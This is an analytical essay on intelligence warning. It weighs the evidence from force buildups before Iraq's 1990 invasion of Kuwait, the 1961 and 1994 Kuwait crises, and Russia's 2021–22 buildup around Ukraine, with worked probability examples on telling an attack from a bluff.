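| 19 July | Two divisions moving towards the border | The DIA's Middle East officer writes that this is "not a rehearsal" |
| 20 July | Tank and artillery battalions 30 miles from the border | DIA digest: significant force unlikely, small incursions possible |
| 21 July | Parts of two more armoured divisions, without supply units | Watch condition III |
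| 22 July | 305 T-72 tanks and 198 artillery pieces north of the border; over 3,000 vehicles driving south | The DIA forms a working group |
| 23 July | More artillery, the first anti-aircraft missiles, and work on a supply site | Kuwait sends forces to the border |
| 24–25 July | | Watch condition II. DIA: Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days but probably won't use force |
| 27 July | The Republican Guard's supply units moving south | DIA digest: tensions subsiding |
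| 1 August | Artillery moving to forward assembly areas | Watch condition I; warnings that an invasion is imminent |
| 2 August | Iraq invades | |

Other observers saw the force grow. On 23 July, Western military attachés reported 30,000 Iraqi soldiers at the border, according to GulfLINK's *USAFE and the Gulf Crisis* (1996), an American air force chronology. Al-Monitor (2015) puts the number at over 100,000 by 25 July. Some of the difference may come from better counting rather than new arrivals.

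On 21 July an analyst could reasonably have doubted that Iraq was preparing to invade, since the tanks had no supply units behind them. By 27 July this objection was much weaker, because the supply units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, were on the road. Yet the DIA's digest reported that day that tensions were easing. The political news had improved, as it had before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Oil ministers were negotiating, and on 26 July Kuwait had partly stood down its infantry and armour.

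The DIA's own staff disagreed. On 25 July senators asked one of its analysts what the indicators of an invasion would be, and he replied that they had already appeared. Two days later the Middle East officer and several analysts told Kuwait's ambassador "unequivocally" that Iraq would invade. Watch condition I was declared on 1 August. This was the first time any American command or agency had declared it before a conflict began, but the invasion was less than a day away.

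### The argument from the size of the force

Pat Lang, a retired army colonel who was the DIA's Middle East officer, had noticed a batch of satellite photographs of southern Iraq on 16 July, according to The Friday Times' *Gulf War Log* (2022). On 30 July he wrote to the agency's director that Saddam was not bluffing. *The Commanders*, the journalist Bob Woodward's book about the Pentagon, quotes his reasoning that because the force was "disproportionate to the task at hand, if it is to bluff", Saddam must intend to use it. The next day Lang added that the force was large enough to conquer Kuwait and the Eastern Province of Saudi Arabia.

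Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, concluded about a week before the invasion that Iraq would attack. He later told Mitzel (*When Will We Listen?*, 1997) that Iraq had deployed many more troops than it needed to seize Kuwait's part of the Rumaila oilfield. He relied mainly on photographs showing the number and location of the troops and gave Saddam's speeches less weight.

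Allen's comparison was good evidence against a small land grab, because Saddam would have had little use for the divisions needed to take a capital if he wanted only an oilfield. It was weaker evidence against a bluff, because he had to assemble a force capable of a full invasion if he wanted Kuwait to fear one. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, agreed at a briefing shortly before the invasion that Saddam would have to make exactly the same preparations whether he planned to invade or only to scare the Kuwaitis.

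Lang's argument is stronger for the last divisions to arrive than for the first. Kuwait had only three active brigades, according to *The Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait* by Hart, an American officer who was advising its army. If, to use invented figures, three Iraqi divisions gave a threat an 80 per cent chance of working and seven gave it 85 per cent, a bluffer would gain little by sending the other four. An invader could use them to win faster, hold the country and guard the Saudi border. By 24 July the DIA already thought Iraq had enough troops to achieve its aims in Kuwait, and more kept arriving.

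However, Kuwait relaxed on 26 July, which gave a bluffer a reason to increase the pressure. Saddam may also have been able to send the extra divisions easily, since Iraq had about a million men under arms. The size of the force should have raised the estimated chance of an invasion, but it did not justify Lang's certainty.

### Why others expected a settlement

General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regarded Lang's message of 30 July as a personal opinion based on no new information. According to *The Commanders*, Iraq still had too little ammunition and too few communications near the border, and no aircraft in place to support a ground attack. In late July, Central Command sent a courier to Kuwait with satellite photographs of a force that looked ready to strike, except that the artillery had not moved forward.

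The political evidence also suggested a bluff. On 25 July Saddam met the American ambassador, April Glaspie. During their conversation Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, telephoned to say that Kuwait had agreed to talks in the Saudi city of Jeddah. Glaspie was encouraged and left on holiday two days later. Chardell reports that Richard Haass, who worked for President Bush's national security adviser, then described the buildup as "a form of gunboat diplomacy that should pass peacefully".

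Mubarak and King Hussein of Jordan gave Washington similar assurances as late as 31 July. They knew Saddam well, but Hart notes that both had received assurances from Iraq. Their messages were therefore largely a single piece of evidence from one source. Saddam would have offered the same assurances whether or not he meant to invade, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Both leaders, like many Western officials, also assumed that one Arab state would not invade another.

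Saddam's speeches were hard to interpret. In April he had threatened to "make fire eat half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq, and several governments correctly understood this as an attempt to deter an Israeli strike. Mitzel goes too far in arguing that Saddam's speeches and the Iraqi press made the invasion of Kuwait a near certainty by 17 July. A leader who wanted only money would have made much the same accusations, and Mitzel chose the quotations knowing that the invasion had followed.

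Powell changed his mind on 1 August, after the CIA reported that all indicators pointed to an invasion and Lang predicted one by the next morning. He urged Cheney to have the White House warn Saddam through secret channels. As far as Powell could tell, nobody acted on the suggestion.

### Can a massive buildup be reassuring?

Some officials came close to treating the buildup as only for show. Grabo's rule for such cases is that a massive buildup is never evidence against an attack, even if it has many other possible explanations.

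A possible objection is that bluffers have to display their forces, while attackers often hide theirs. If, for example, 90 per cent of bluffers and 60 per cent of attackers mass their troops openly, an open buildup seems to be evidence against an attack.

A massive buildup that is more common before bluffs than before attacks lowers the probability of an attack only if the analyst already knows that one or the other is under way. Suppose that, in 100 tense disputes, the stronger side is planning an attack in 2, bluffing in 8 and doing neither in 90. Suppose also that a massive buildup appears in 60 per cent of the planned attacks, 90 per cent of the bluffs and 1 per cent of the other disputes. On average, buildups would then appear in 1.2 planned attacks, 7.2 bluffs and 0.9 other disputes. Seeing a buildup should therefore raise the analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack from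 2 to about 13 per cent, even though a bluff is now six times as likely as an attack, up from four times.

Grabo's rule is therefore sound for comparing the situation with the one before the troops moved. An analyst who followed it in July 1990 would not have become less worried as tanks arrived, but could not have used it to decide how much more worried to be.

### The Iraqi plan

After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, researchers gained access to captured Iraqi records and to officers who had served under Saddam. *Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008) draws on both. One of its main sources is the memoir of General Ra'ad Hamdani, whose armoured brigade led the Republican Guard's advance into Kuwait.

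Hamdani received an order to move south on 15 July, two days before Saddam's public threat. When his officers asked why, he told them it was probably a show of force to pressure Kuwait. He believed this himself. On 20 July his division commander asked him to swear an oath of secrecy beside a Koran, then told him they were going to occupy all of Kuwait. Hamdani had expected to retake a disputed strip of the border at most.

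Until 20 July, a spy in the brigade would therefore have reported, and believed, that the movement was a bluff. Even a much more senior source might not have known about the invasion, since the army's chief of staff says he learned of it only afterwards. Lang had called the movement "not a rehearsal" a day before Hamdani heard the plan.

The plan also explains several of the preparations that Powell and others had failed to find:

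- **Supplies.** Hamdani's brigade had to drive about 160 kilometres to the coast south of Kuwait City. Supply and administrative units would follow about a day behind. Until they arrived, the armoured units would use Kuwait's own fuel stations, water and hospitals.
- **Artillery.** Hamdani planned no preliminary shelling, because surprise mattered most and he wanted few casualties. His tanks were to fire only high-explosive shells, to frighten Kuwaiti crews without destroying their vehicles.
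- **Aircraft.** Iraqi aircraft bombed Kuwait's international airport on the first morning. They had either moved in the last few days or had no need to move.

A missing preparation is evidence against an attack only if the attacker would probably need it. Suppose an analyst thinks that 90 per cent of attackers and 30 per cent of bluffers bring up full supplies. Missing supplies are then seven times as likely if the buildup is a bluff, and they lower the probability of attack from 50 to about 13 per cent. If the target is small, rich and weakly defended, perhaps only 40 per cent of attackers would wait for full supplies, and their absence would lower the probability only from 50 to about 46 per cent. The section on attackers who skip the expected preparations covers this problem more generally.

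The artillery was still a useful indicator, though for a different reason than analysts probably had in mind. The Republican Guard wanted some of its guns just behind the leading tanks to light the road ahead with flares, so the guns had to move forward even if no bombardment was planned. But anyone who waited for the guns to move had at most a day's warning.

Iraq also made preparations that a bluffer would have had little reason to make in secret. In the first half of July its aircraft flew four reconnaissance missions over Kuwait and brought back more than 800 images of important sites. Later that month an officer disguised as a merchant scouted the invasion routes. Hamdani was about to cross the border himself, dressed as a sergeant collecting supplies, when his commander called him back on 31 July. None of this appears in the DIA's chronology. The scouting would have been much better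 evidence of an invasion than another hundred tanks, if American intelligence had known about it.

### When Saddam decided

Saddam had ordered a plan for "retrieving Kuwait" early that summer, and by 31 July the Republican Guard had a date and time for the attack. But according to Chardell, Saddam and a few advisers did not make the final decision until shortly before midnight on 1 August, after his negotiators had returned from Jeddah with nothing. Chardell writes that Iraq had one plan to take the disputed islands and advance 30 to 50 kilometres into Kuwait, and another to seize the whole country, and that the smaller plan was the more likely one until late July.

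These accounts are compatible if the date set by 31 July was an order that Saddam could still cancel. They are harder to reconcile on the smaller plan, because on 20 July Hamdani was already preparing to occupy all of Kuwait. Perhaps Saddam still leaned towards the smaller operation but had the army prepare for the larger one, since a force ready to occupy the whole country could also take two islands.

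If Chardell is right, Iraq had made no firm decision to attack when its troops first moved, so American analysts could not have discovered one. The deployment was both a threat and a preparation for attack, and those who called it coercion on 20 July may have been correct at the time. They went wrong later, when they took that interpretation as a reason to expect peace.

A forecast that depended on Kuwait's response would have been more useful. Suppose Kuwait had a 60 per cent chance of refusing Saddam's terms, and Iraq had a 70 per cent chance of attacking if Kuwait refused and a 5 per cent chance if Kuwait gave way. The overall chance of an attack would be 44 per cent (42 plus 2), and it would rise to 70 per cent if the talks failed. The DIA made such a forecast on 30 July, when it wrote in its digest that some military action was likely "if Kuwait is resolute". Hart recalls that the Kuwaitis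 were determined not to surrender territory or cancel all of Iraq's debt, so there was good reason to expect the talks to fail.

Such a forecast still requires knowing what would satisfy the side making the threats. Most American officials assumed that Kuwait could buy Saddam off. Chardell argues that Saddam sincerely believed Kuwait was helping the United States and Israel to destroy his government. He bases this partly on records of Saddam's private conversations, which matched his public speeches. If so, even a generous payment might not have prevented the invasion.

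### Britain's deployment in 1961

Iraq had threatened Kuwait before. In June 1961 Kuwait ended its old treaty with Britain, and in exchange Britain promised to defend Kuwait on request. Iraq's ruler, Abdul Karim Qasim, then declared that Kuwait belonged to Iraq. Mobley's *Gauging the Iraqi Threat to Kuwait in the 1960s* uses declassified British records to describe what followed.

The British embassy in Baghdad reported that Iraq was preparing to send tanks south, and that railway wagons and tank transporters were gathering in the capital. It also heard that Iraq's housing minister had orders to plan housing in Kuwait, and that a finance official had lost his leave because he had to add Kuwait to the budget. If true, the last two reports were excellent evidence of a planned invasion, because they described unpublicized work that would be useful only after a conquest.

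Britain landed troops in Kuwait at the beginning of July 1961, and Iraq did not invade. Reconnaissance aircraft then searched for the Iraqi tanks for weeks, often through heavy haze, without finding them. In mid-August the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepared Britain's national assessments, still had no confirmation that the Iraqi armoured regiment had moved south. The British ambassador believed that the Iraqi force had turned back.

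Mitzel compares 1961 favourably with 1990, because Britain "correctly assessed the threat" and acted in time. The records don't support such a confident judgment. Qasim may have given up because British troops arrived, or he may never have intended to attack. In December 1961, new reports of an invasion alarmed London again. A reconnaissance flight on 23 December convinced the committee that it could discount most of them.

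Britain's evidence in 1961 was much weaker than America's in 1990. It sent troops because of one armoured regiment that it could not find, whereas American satellites had photographed hundreds of tanks. But Britain had promised to defend Kuwait, and its analysts expected four days' warning of a large attack and perhaps none of a small one, so it could not safely wait to find out whether Qasim was bluffing. In 1990 the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and Kuwait did not ask for help, even after seeing the satellite photographs. When Hart visited Kuwaiti brigades in the last week of July, most of their senior officers were on summer leave.

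### The second buildup, in October 1994

Iraq moved Republican Guard troops towards Kuwait again in October 1994, more than three years after Kuwait's liberation. Saddam wanted the United Nations to lift the sanctions it had imposed after his invasion. This time the United States sent reinforcements quickly, and Iraq withdrew.

According to *The CIA's Weakest Link*, satellite photographs arrived just in time for the defence secretary, William Perry, to arrange a thin defence. One official thought a delay of three or four days would have been too long. The Republican Guard could have overwhelmed the single Marine brigade available, so the United States was partly bluffing too. Analysts who later reviewed older photographs found signs that Iraq had been gathering the force for weeks.

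The photographs may have prevented a war, as the article suggests, but Saddam could also have been trying to draw attention to the sanctions, in which case he would have withdrawn anyway. As in 1961, nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the reinforcements, so it is misleading to use one invasion in these three Iraqi buildups as a base rate. Foreign troops had arrived to defend Kuwait in the two crises that ended peacefully, but not in 1990.

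## Russia's buildup around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia spent eleven months gathering the force that invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Commercial satellites photographed its camps, and people posted videos of passing military trains online, so governments mostly agreed on where the troops were. As with Iraq in July 1990, they disagreed about whether the troops were there to attack or to intimidate, and some still doubted an attack on the evening before the invasion.

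Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and backed separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Analysts counted its forces mainly in battalion tactical groups, units of several hundred professional soldiers that combine infantry, tanks, artillery and air defence. Russia's defence minister said in August 2021 that the army had 168 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2022).

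| Stage | Present | Absent | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | Units far from home; equipment left near Ukraine | Crews staying with the equipment | Whether Russia wanted concessions or a war |
| August–September 2021 | Rehearsals by units that later attacked | A large force near the border | Whether units stayed in Belarus with ammunition |
| October–December 2021 | A new regiment; medical and fuel units | Many of the crews; national mobilisation | Whether Russia had enough artillery in place |
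| January–9 February 2022 | Far-eastern units in Belarus; crews arriving | National mobilisation | Blood, field hospitals, size of the force |
| 10–24 February 2022 | Troops near the border; a military bridge; embassy departures | National mobilisation; orders that Kyiv expected | The announced withdrawal |

### Spring and summer 2021

In March 2021 most combat units of the 41st Army travelled from Siberia to Pogonovo, a training range south of Voronezh in western Russia. Muzyka (2022), in *When Russia Went to War*, calls this the start of the largest deployment exercise in the Russian armed forces' history. Other units set up a storage area in Crimea for the 58th Army, normally based in the Caucasus. Ukrainian sources put the total at up to 80,000 troops. Moscow described the movements as a surprise inspection and ordered the troops home in late April, but they left much of their heavy equipment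 behind.

The stored equipment was weak evidence of a planned attack. Tanks can be stored for years, and leaving them in the west could save the army a long rail journey before the large exercise due in September. But the equipment shortened any later buildup, because crews travel much faster than tanks. The spring deployment may also have been an attempt at coercion. The analyst Robert Lee told MPs at a UK parliamentary hearing that Russia had probably wanted something in the spring, failed to get it, and was now trying again.

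The September exercise, Zapad-2021, was part of a series that rotates each year among Russia's four main military districts. It centred on Mulino, far from Ukraine. Muzyka thinks Russia probably already had plans for an invasion and used Zapad to practise cooperation between units that would later fight together, including the airborne and special forces that attacked Hostomel airport, outside Kyiv. In August, formations in southern Russia had also rehearsed a joint operation across a theatre of war. Because Russia holds a major exercise every year, an observer could not have learned much from these rehearsals at the time.

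Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, report that British officials became increasingly worried towards the end of 2021 because prominent units from the Zapad exercise had remained in Belarus, along with large ammunition stockpiles. Their continued presence would have been one of the best indicators that year, because an exercise that has ended doesn't explain leftover ammunition.

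Muzyka's account is hard to reconcile with theirs. He describes part of the 41st Army moving from Pogonovo to Mulino for Zapad, and the army then moving to Yelnya, all inside Russia. In his account, a different exercise the following January explained the arrival of Russian forces in Belarus. The two accounts may concern different units, but their claim about Belarus needs better support before anyone treats it as a clear early warning.

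### The autumn return

The 41st Army moved to Yelnya, north of Ukraine, to make room at Pogonovo for the 1st Guards Tank Army, which began arriving in November. In December, units of the 6th Army reached training areas near Kursk. Before March 2021 Russia had kept only 20 to 25 battalion tactical groups near Ukraine. By November it had 41, with 94,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' *Full-scale invasion of Ukraine still unlikely, yet local escalation probable* (2022).

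Muzyka regards a smaller change as a key indicator. Russia used stored equipment to create a new motor rifle regiment at Valuyki, close to the border. Exercises train existing regiments, so an army has little reason to form a new one for an exercise. However, Russia had been strengthening its permanent forces near Ukraine since 2014 and had created two new armies there, so the regiment was better evidence against an exercise than for an attack that winter.

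CNN reported in December that Russia was setting up medical units and fuel supplies that could sustain a long conflict. But the Kyiv Independent wrote that many expert groups, including the Institute for the Study of War, still saw no large-scale mobilisation of artillery. Muzyka, who used only public information, had warned in late November that an attack was "a real possibility".

### The Allied Resolve exercise

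On 18 January 2022 Russian officials said they were sending troops from the far east to Belarus for joint war games, as Isachenkov (2022) reported in *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions*. The main exercise, Allied Resolve, was to run from 10 to 20 February. It gave Russia a reason to put an army on Ukraine's northern border, within reach of Kyiv.

Russia's transfer of troops to Belarus seems to have begun ten days before the surprise inspection given as its official explanation. Seheda, Viedienieiev and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Eve of the Invasion* that the inspection, held in Russia's Eastern Military District on 14 January, prompted the transfer. But the defence intelligence company Janes dates the first movements to 4 January. Its report *Russian build-up on Ukrainian border enters new stage* (2022) adds that the first units had reached Belarus by 17 January,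 after crossing almost the whole of Russia. Grabo's practice of listing events by the date they happened would have revealed the discrepancy.

Janes also found that the district had sent at least 15 units from all four of its armies and the Pacific Fleet, although its ground forces usually stay in the far east. The deployment included ballistic missiles, long-range rocket launchers, and the communications and supply units of a whole army.

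The force may also have been much larger than the exercise needed. In *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine* (2022), CSIS, a Washington think tank, expected 30,000 to 35,000 Russian troops in Belarus. Seheda and colleagues say only 10,000 to 12,000 took part in the active phase. If both figures are right, about two thirds of the Russian troops had no role in the drill that was supposed to explain their presence. The figures are uncertain, though. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, later said 20,000 Russians had attacked from his country.

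In mid-January Janes counted enough equipment near Ukraine for 50 to 65 Russian battalion tactical groups, but not enough troops to operate it all. It thought Russia could bring in the missing troops within about 72 hours. Cloud often blocked the satellites' view that month, and Russian security services tried to close websites that tracked railway wagons. But a satellite photograph of the camp at Yelnya on 19 January showed that heaters had melted the snow on some of the tents and foot traffic had turned the ground around them to mud.

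The arrival of crews was a much better indicator of timing than the arrival of tanks. An army can leave tanks in a field for a year, but thousands of soldiers living in tents need food and heating every day, and their training and morale suffer. The crews' arrival could still have been a bluff, because a government that only wants to look ready to attack also needs soldiers in its tanks.

On 11 January 2022 Russia announced drills for 3,000 soldiers in four regions near Ukraine. Seheda and colleagues recall that leading Ukrainian experts thought these drills were not offensive, partly because the troops weren't practising the capture of airfields, which they had done in 2021. But Grabo found that attackers often rehearse months ahead and then stop. Russian helicopters landed airborne troops at Hostomel airport six weeks after the announcement.

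### The blood reports

On 28 January 2022, three American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies to its formations near Ukraine. According to VOA's *Officials Say Russia Moved Blood Supplies Near Ukraine, Adding to US Concern* (2022), which carried the story, the officials spoke anonymously. They would not say exactly when the United States had detected the movement, but two of them said it had happened within recent weeks. The Pentagon had already mentioned Russian "medical support", but not blood.

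Ben Hodges, a retired American general, told Reuters that having blood supplies in place did not guarantee an attack, but that "you would not execute another attack unless you have that in hand". If he was right, a lack of blood supplies would have been strong evidence that no attack was close, but his statement does not show how often armies move blood supplies without attacking.

The next day two defence officials gave CNN a similar account, though one cautioned that blood was not an absolute indicator of an invasion, only one element among many (Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance, *US officials*, 2022). Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military, wrote in tweets quoted by The Jewish Press (2022) that, if the report was true, key indicators of a large operation were starting to appear. He added that certain elements were still missing, including the arrival of personnel to man the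 equipment already in place. He thought Russia might be able to act within a few weeks, and it attacked just under four weeks later.

Ukraine's defence ministry rejected the report of Russian blood supplies at the border, and Hanna Maliar, a deputy minister, called it "not true". In a statement that appears in Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*, the ministry said that no official source in a partner country had confirmed the report, and that neither Ukraine's own monitoring nor its exchanges with foreign intelligence services had recorded any such activity. It described such reports as "information and psychological warfare" meant to cause fear and panic.

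The ministry was right to object to anonymous sources. The two officials who spoke to CNN may have been among the three who spoke to Reuters, or may have relied on the same intelligence, so CNN's story did little to confirm the Reuters report. The ministry's own monitoring was not strong evidence either, because blood travels in ordinary-looking refrigerated vehicles that Ukraine could easily have missed inside Russia.

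Both governments had other reasons for their statements. Kyiv was trying to protect its economy from talk of war, and President Volodymyr Zelensky asked foreign leaders that same day not to spread panic. Washington was publishing intelligence to persuade its allies and expose Russia's preparations. Gustafson and colleagues later listed the blood supplies among the key indicators, but their source is the same Reuters report.

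If the report of blood deliveries was accurate, it was good evidence against an ordinary exercise, but few people in Kyiv still believed that Russia was only holding one. Maliar and the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, thought Moscow was using the troops mainly to blackmail the West and destabilise Ukraine. The deliveries were much less useful for distinguishing an attack from a threat of that kind than for judging when an attack might come. Red cells keep for about six weeks, so if Russia delivered them in mid-January, it had to use or replace them by about the end of February.

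Field hospitals were easier to observe. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, and two colleagues at a Kyiv think tank, Frolova and Pavliuchyk, listed the number of mobile hospitals and how quickly they were staffed as indicators of an attack. Their paper *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?* analysed the situation on 23 January and found no evidence that Russia's medical services were ready. Three weeks later, they reported that the Russian troops did have medical support units.

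### The last two weeks

*Can Ukraine really be invaded?* (Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2022) reports 87 battalion tactical groups and about 147,000 Russian personnel around Ukraine by 12 February 2022. Muzyka counted about 98 groups that month and was sure he had missed some. American estimates just before the invasion were 120 groups and 150,000 to 190,000 personnel. Twelve large landing ships were in the Black Sea.

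In mid-February the troops moved from their camps to staging areas near the border, with supply and medical units. Helicopters moved forward to support them. Commercial satellite images showed a military pontoon bridge across the Pripyat, in Belarus, a few kilometres from Ukraine. The bridge would help troops in southern Belarus reach the roads that lead past Chernobyl to the western side of Kyiv. Because Allied Resolve was under way, the bridge was better evidence of the route an attack might take than of whether one was coming.

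On 15 February Russia's defence ministry announced that some units had finished their exercises and were returning to base. The United States had warned that an attack might come on the 16th, so the announcement seemed to discredit the warning. But observers could check it by counting the troops. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) reports that Jim Hockenhull, the head of British defence intelligence, told journalists he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that Russia was still building up its forces. Muzyka allows that a few formations may have left, but says that others more than replaced them. The announcement was a reason for more suspicion, because a government that wanted to reduce tension would have gained by letting others see its troops leave.

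Allied Resolve was due to end on 20 February, but the Russian troops stayed. Belarus's defence ministry said the two countries would continue checking their forces because of increased military activity near their borders and the worsening situation in the Donbas. An exercise that continues past its announced end is much more suspicious than one that has just begun, but this indicator appeared only four days before the invasion.

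Russia's embassy departures also became more informative as they continued. Russia had been withdrawing diplomats from Kyiv for weeks, and staff had burned documents at some of its missions. On 23 February it withdrew its personnel from every mission in Ukraine. The earlier departures could have been part of a threat, but closing every post deprived Russia of contacts it would need for negotiations. By 11 February, more than 20 countries had also joined the United States in urging their citizens to leave Ukraine, but many were presumably acting on the American warning, so their decisions were not independent evidence of Russia's plans.

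On 21 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin recognised the two separatist territories in the Donbas as independent states and ordered troops into them as "peacekeepers". This gave Russia a pretext for war, and it was also consistent with the limited operation in the east that many Ukrainian officials had expected.

### An invasion planned for little resistance

Several indicators were missing because Russia had prepared only for a short campaign. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank with access to Ukrainian military data, reports that Moscow planned to invade over ten days and then occupy the country. Gustafson and colleagues write that Russia's logistic preparations could not support more than four days of operations. Some soldiers had packed dress uniforms, apparently for a victory parade.

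Russian intelligence services studied political attitudes in Ukraine shortly before the invasion and found considerable discontent. Putin seems to have taken this as confirmation that Ukrainians would not fight for their government. Because Moscow expected a short campaign, its lack of large stockpiles was poor evidence that Russia would not attack, though it was good evidence that Russia was not ready for a long war.

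Russia also kept the plan from many of its own soldiers. According to the Congressional Research Service, captured troops and intercepted communications showed that many units did not learn they would invade until shortly beforehand. A soldier who told his mother in early February that he was on exercise may have believed it, just as General Hamdani believed in July 1990 that his brigade was going south only to put pressure on Kuwait. Intercepted calls from soldiers who did not know the plan could not have revealed it.

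Because of the secrecy, Russian units also skipped the small preparations usually made just before an attack. Abdalla and colleagues write that officials in Kyiv had focused on one sign of an imminent invasion, namely orders for certain tactical preparations that they considered essential. No such orders appeared before 24 February, although the Ukrainians were right that a competent attacker would have given them. RUSI concludes that the secrecy that made Russia's deception work also left its troops unprepared to carry out the plan.

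Russia's command structure was incomplete even after the war began. Ukrainian analysts reported on 12 February that a joint command system was working in Russia and Belarus. Once the war started, however, each Russian army seemed to be fighting under its own headquarters, and American officials could not identify an overall commander. Russia did not appoint one until April, too late for the appointment to warn analysts of the invasion.

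Some preparations made more sense for an occupation than for a battle. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues noted in January that Russia's National Guard, an internal security force, had trained in Belarus and Crimea throughout 2021. They thought it might be preparing to operate in occupied territory, especially in eastern Ukraine. When Russia invaded, guardsmen advanced alongside the army and sometimes ahead of it, though they were not trained or equipped for conventional combat. Moscow probably sent them to control protests against a new pro-Russian government. Policing cities takes fewer troops than fighting for them, so the guardsmen were also a clue to how Russia expected the war to go.

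### Why the services disagreed

US officials say that, besides collecting photographs, their agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained "extraordinary detail" on its plans. By October 2021 the agencies were telling the White House that a major attack was likely and that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. Britain's foreign intelligence service also supplied reports on Russian intentions.

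The general who later took charge of French military intelligence said the service had a "clear and comprehensive" understanding of the buildup. But its analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. Intelligence from allies changed their minds on the evening before the invasion.

In late January Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. This was close to the American position, since the White House had also said in December that Putin had not decided. The two countries' assessments later diverged. Shortly before the invasion, Kahl reportedly told the director of the CIA that it would not happen, and he was in Ukraine when it began.

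Ukrainian experts focused on the size of the force. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues argued in January that Russia would need several hundred thousand troops to capture and hold most of Ukraine. Russia had about 127,000 nearby, no more than the previous April, and was not mobilising or forming strategic reserves. They wrote that real preparations for a large invasion "would have been much more noticeable". Reznikov also saw little change since the previous spring, except in Belarus.

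They correctly predicted that an advance on Kyiv would be slow, that mud would hinder heavy vehicles, and that Russia would suffer heavy losses. Russia failed to take Kyiv and announced in late March 2022 that it would withdraw from the area. But Russia's decision to attack depended on whether Putin thought the force was large enough.

Russia's lack of mobilisation, like the lack of supplies behind Iraq's army in 1990, was strong evidence against an attack only if the attacker expected a hard fight. Two analysts who read the photographs the same way could therefore reach very different conclusions about the likelihood of an attack, depending on how hard they thought Putin expected the fight to be.

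American analysts probably found the invasion easier to believe in because they, like Moscow, wrongly expected Ukraine's defences to fail quickly. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls being told that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. Analysts who expected this had no reason to think the Russian force was too small. The Ukrainians knew their own army better, so they had more reason to think the force too small and were less likely to foresee the invasion.

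Gustafson and colleagues and Muzyka both attribute the disbelief that Russia would invade to mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons as the analyst would. This fits Zagorodnyuk and colleagues, who explicitly relied on Putin's ability "to think rationally". But a rational leader with bad information could also have invaded. The doubters needed evidence that Putin expected to win easily, which photographs of tanks could not provide. American reports that Moscow expected to take Kyiv in three days could provide it, but allied governments had to decide whether to trust them.

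Sceptics had some reasons to doubt American and British warnings that Russia would invade. The two countries' intelligence had been wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, and their predicted dates for this invasion, including 20 January and 16 February, also passed without an attack. Kahl later said that the two countries had been "a little more courageous" in their judgments and had eventually got the timing right after earlier mistakes. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues suggested that Washington was publicising Russia's plans in order to restrain Moscow. Washington could plausibly have had this motive and still been right about the invasion.

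Some analysts also failed to revise their estimates when indicators that had been missing appeared. On 23 January, Zagorodnyuk and colleagues noted that Russia lacked a tested command system and a medical service ready for an operation. By 12 February, they reported that Russia had a working command system, medical support and about 20,000 more troops. Their assessment of the main scenarios had not changed. The lack of mobilisation still justified some doubt, but the other changes should at least have raised their estimate of the probability of a large invasion.

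Ukrainian leaders' public statements are an unreliable guide to what they believed. Zelensky feared that panic would damage the economy and make people flee, and put the economic cost of the invasion scares at more than $15 billion. He also seems to have really doubted that Russia would invade. One of his intelligence advisers recalled believing until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the Donbas. They thought that the terrain north of Kyiv was bad for an offensive and that the troops in Belarus were too few to take the city, so they treated those troops as a diversion. As a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1 at the start of the invasion. But in case the planners were wrong, Ukraine had also moved aircraft, air defences and weapons stocks away from their usual sites, and many of them survived the first strikes.

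### What the physical evidence and the secret sources established

By the end of January, the physical evidence made it very unlikely that the buildup was an ordinary exercise. Russia had brought units from its Pacific coast, filled its camps with soldiers and gathered roughly four times its usual number of battalion tactical groups. By mid-February, the evidence also showed that Russia could attack at short notice. Estonia's foreign intelligence service said publicly that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision.

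The physical evidence showed much less about whether Putin would make that decision. Muzyka argues that the buildup was too large to be meant only to put pressure on Kyiv. Pat Lang had made the same argument about Iraq's army in 1990, and both are open to the objection that a bluffer also needs a convincing force. Muzyka also wrote after the invasion, when the scale of the buildup was easier to interpret. During the buildup, Lee told British MPs that escalation was more likely than not, but not inevitable, which seems a reasonable judgment from public evidence.

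Secret sources indicated that Russia was planning to take Kyiv and replace the government, which troop positions alone could not establish. In January 2022 the American government said that Russian intelligence was recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the country. Like the 1961 report that an Iraqi official was adding Kuwait to the budget, this described secret preparations that would be useful mainly after a conquest.

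However, having a plan to attack did not mean that Russia had decided to carry it out. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues accepted that Russia might have a plan to attack Kyiv, but thought it would do so only if Ukraine seemed divided, unprepared or short of foreign support. The American government did not say that Putin had made a decision until 18 February, when President Joe Biden said he was convinced an attack would come within days.

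The physical evidence also helped confirm the secret reports. In December 2021, when American officials counted 70,000 Russian troops near Ukraine, they said Russia could soon have up to 175,000, in about 100 battalion tactical groups, ready for an offensive early in 2022. The force grew to about that size on roughly that schedule. A buildup meant only to coerce might have grown the same way, but the match gave analysts more reason to trust the sources behind the forecast.

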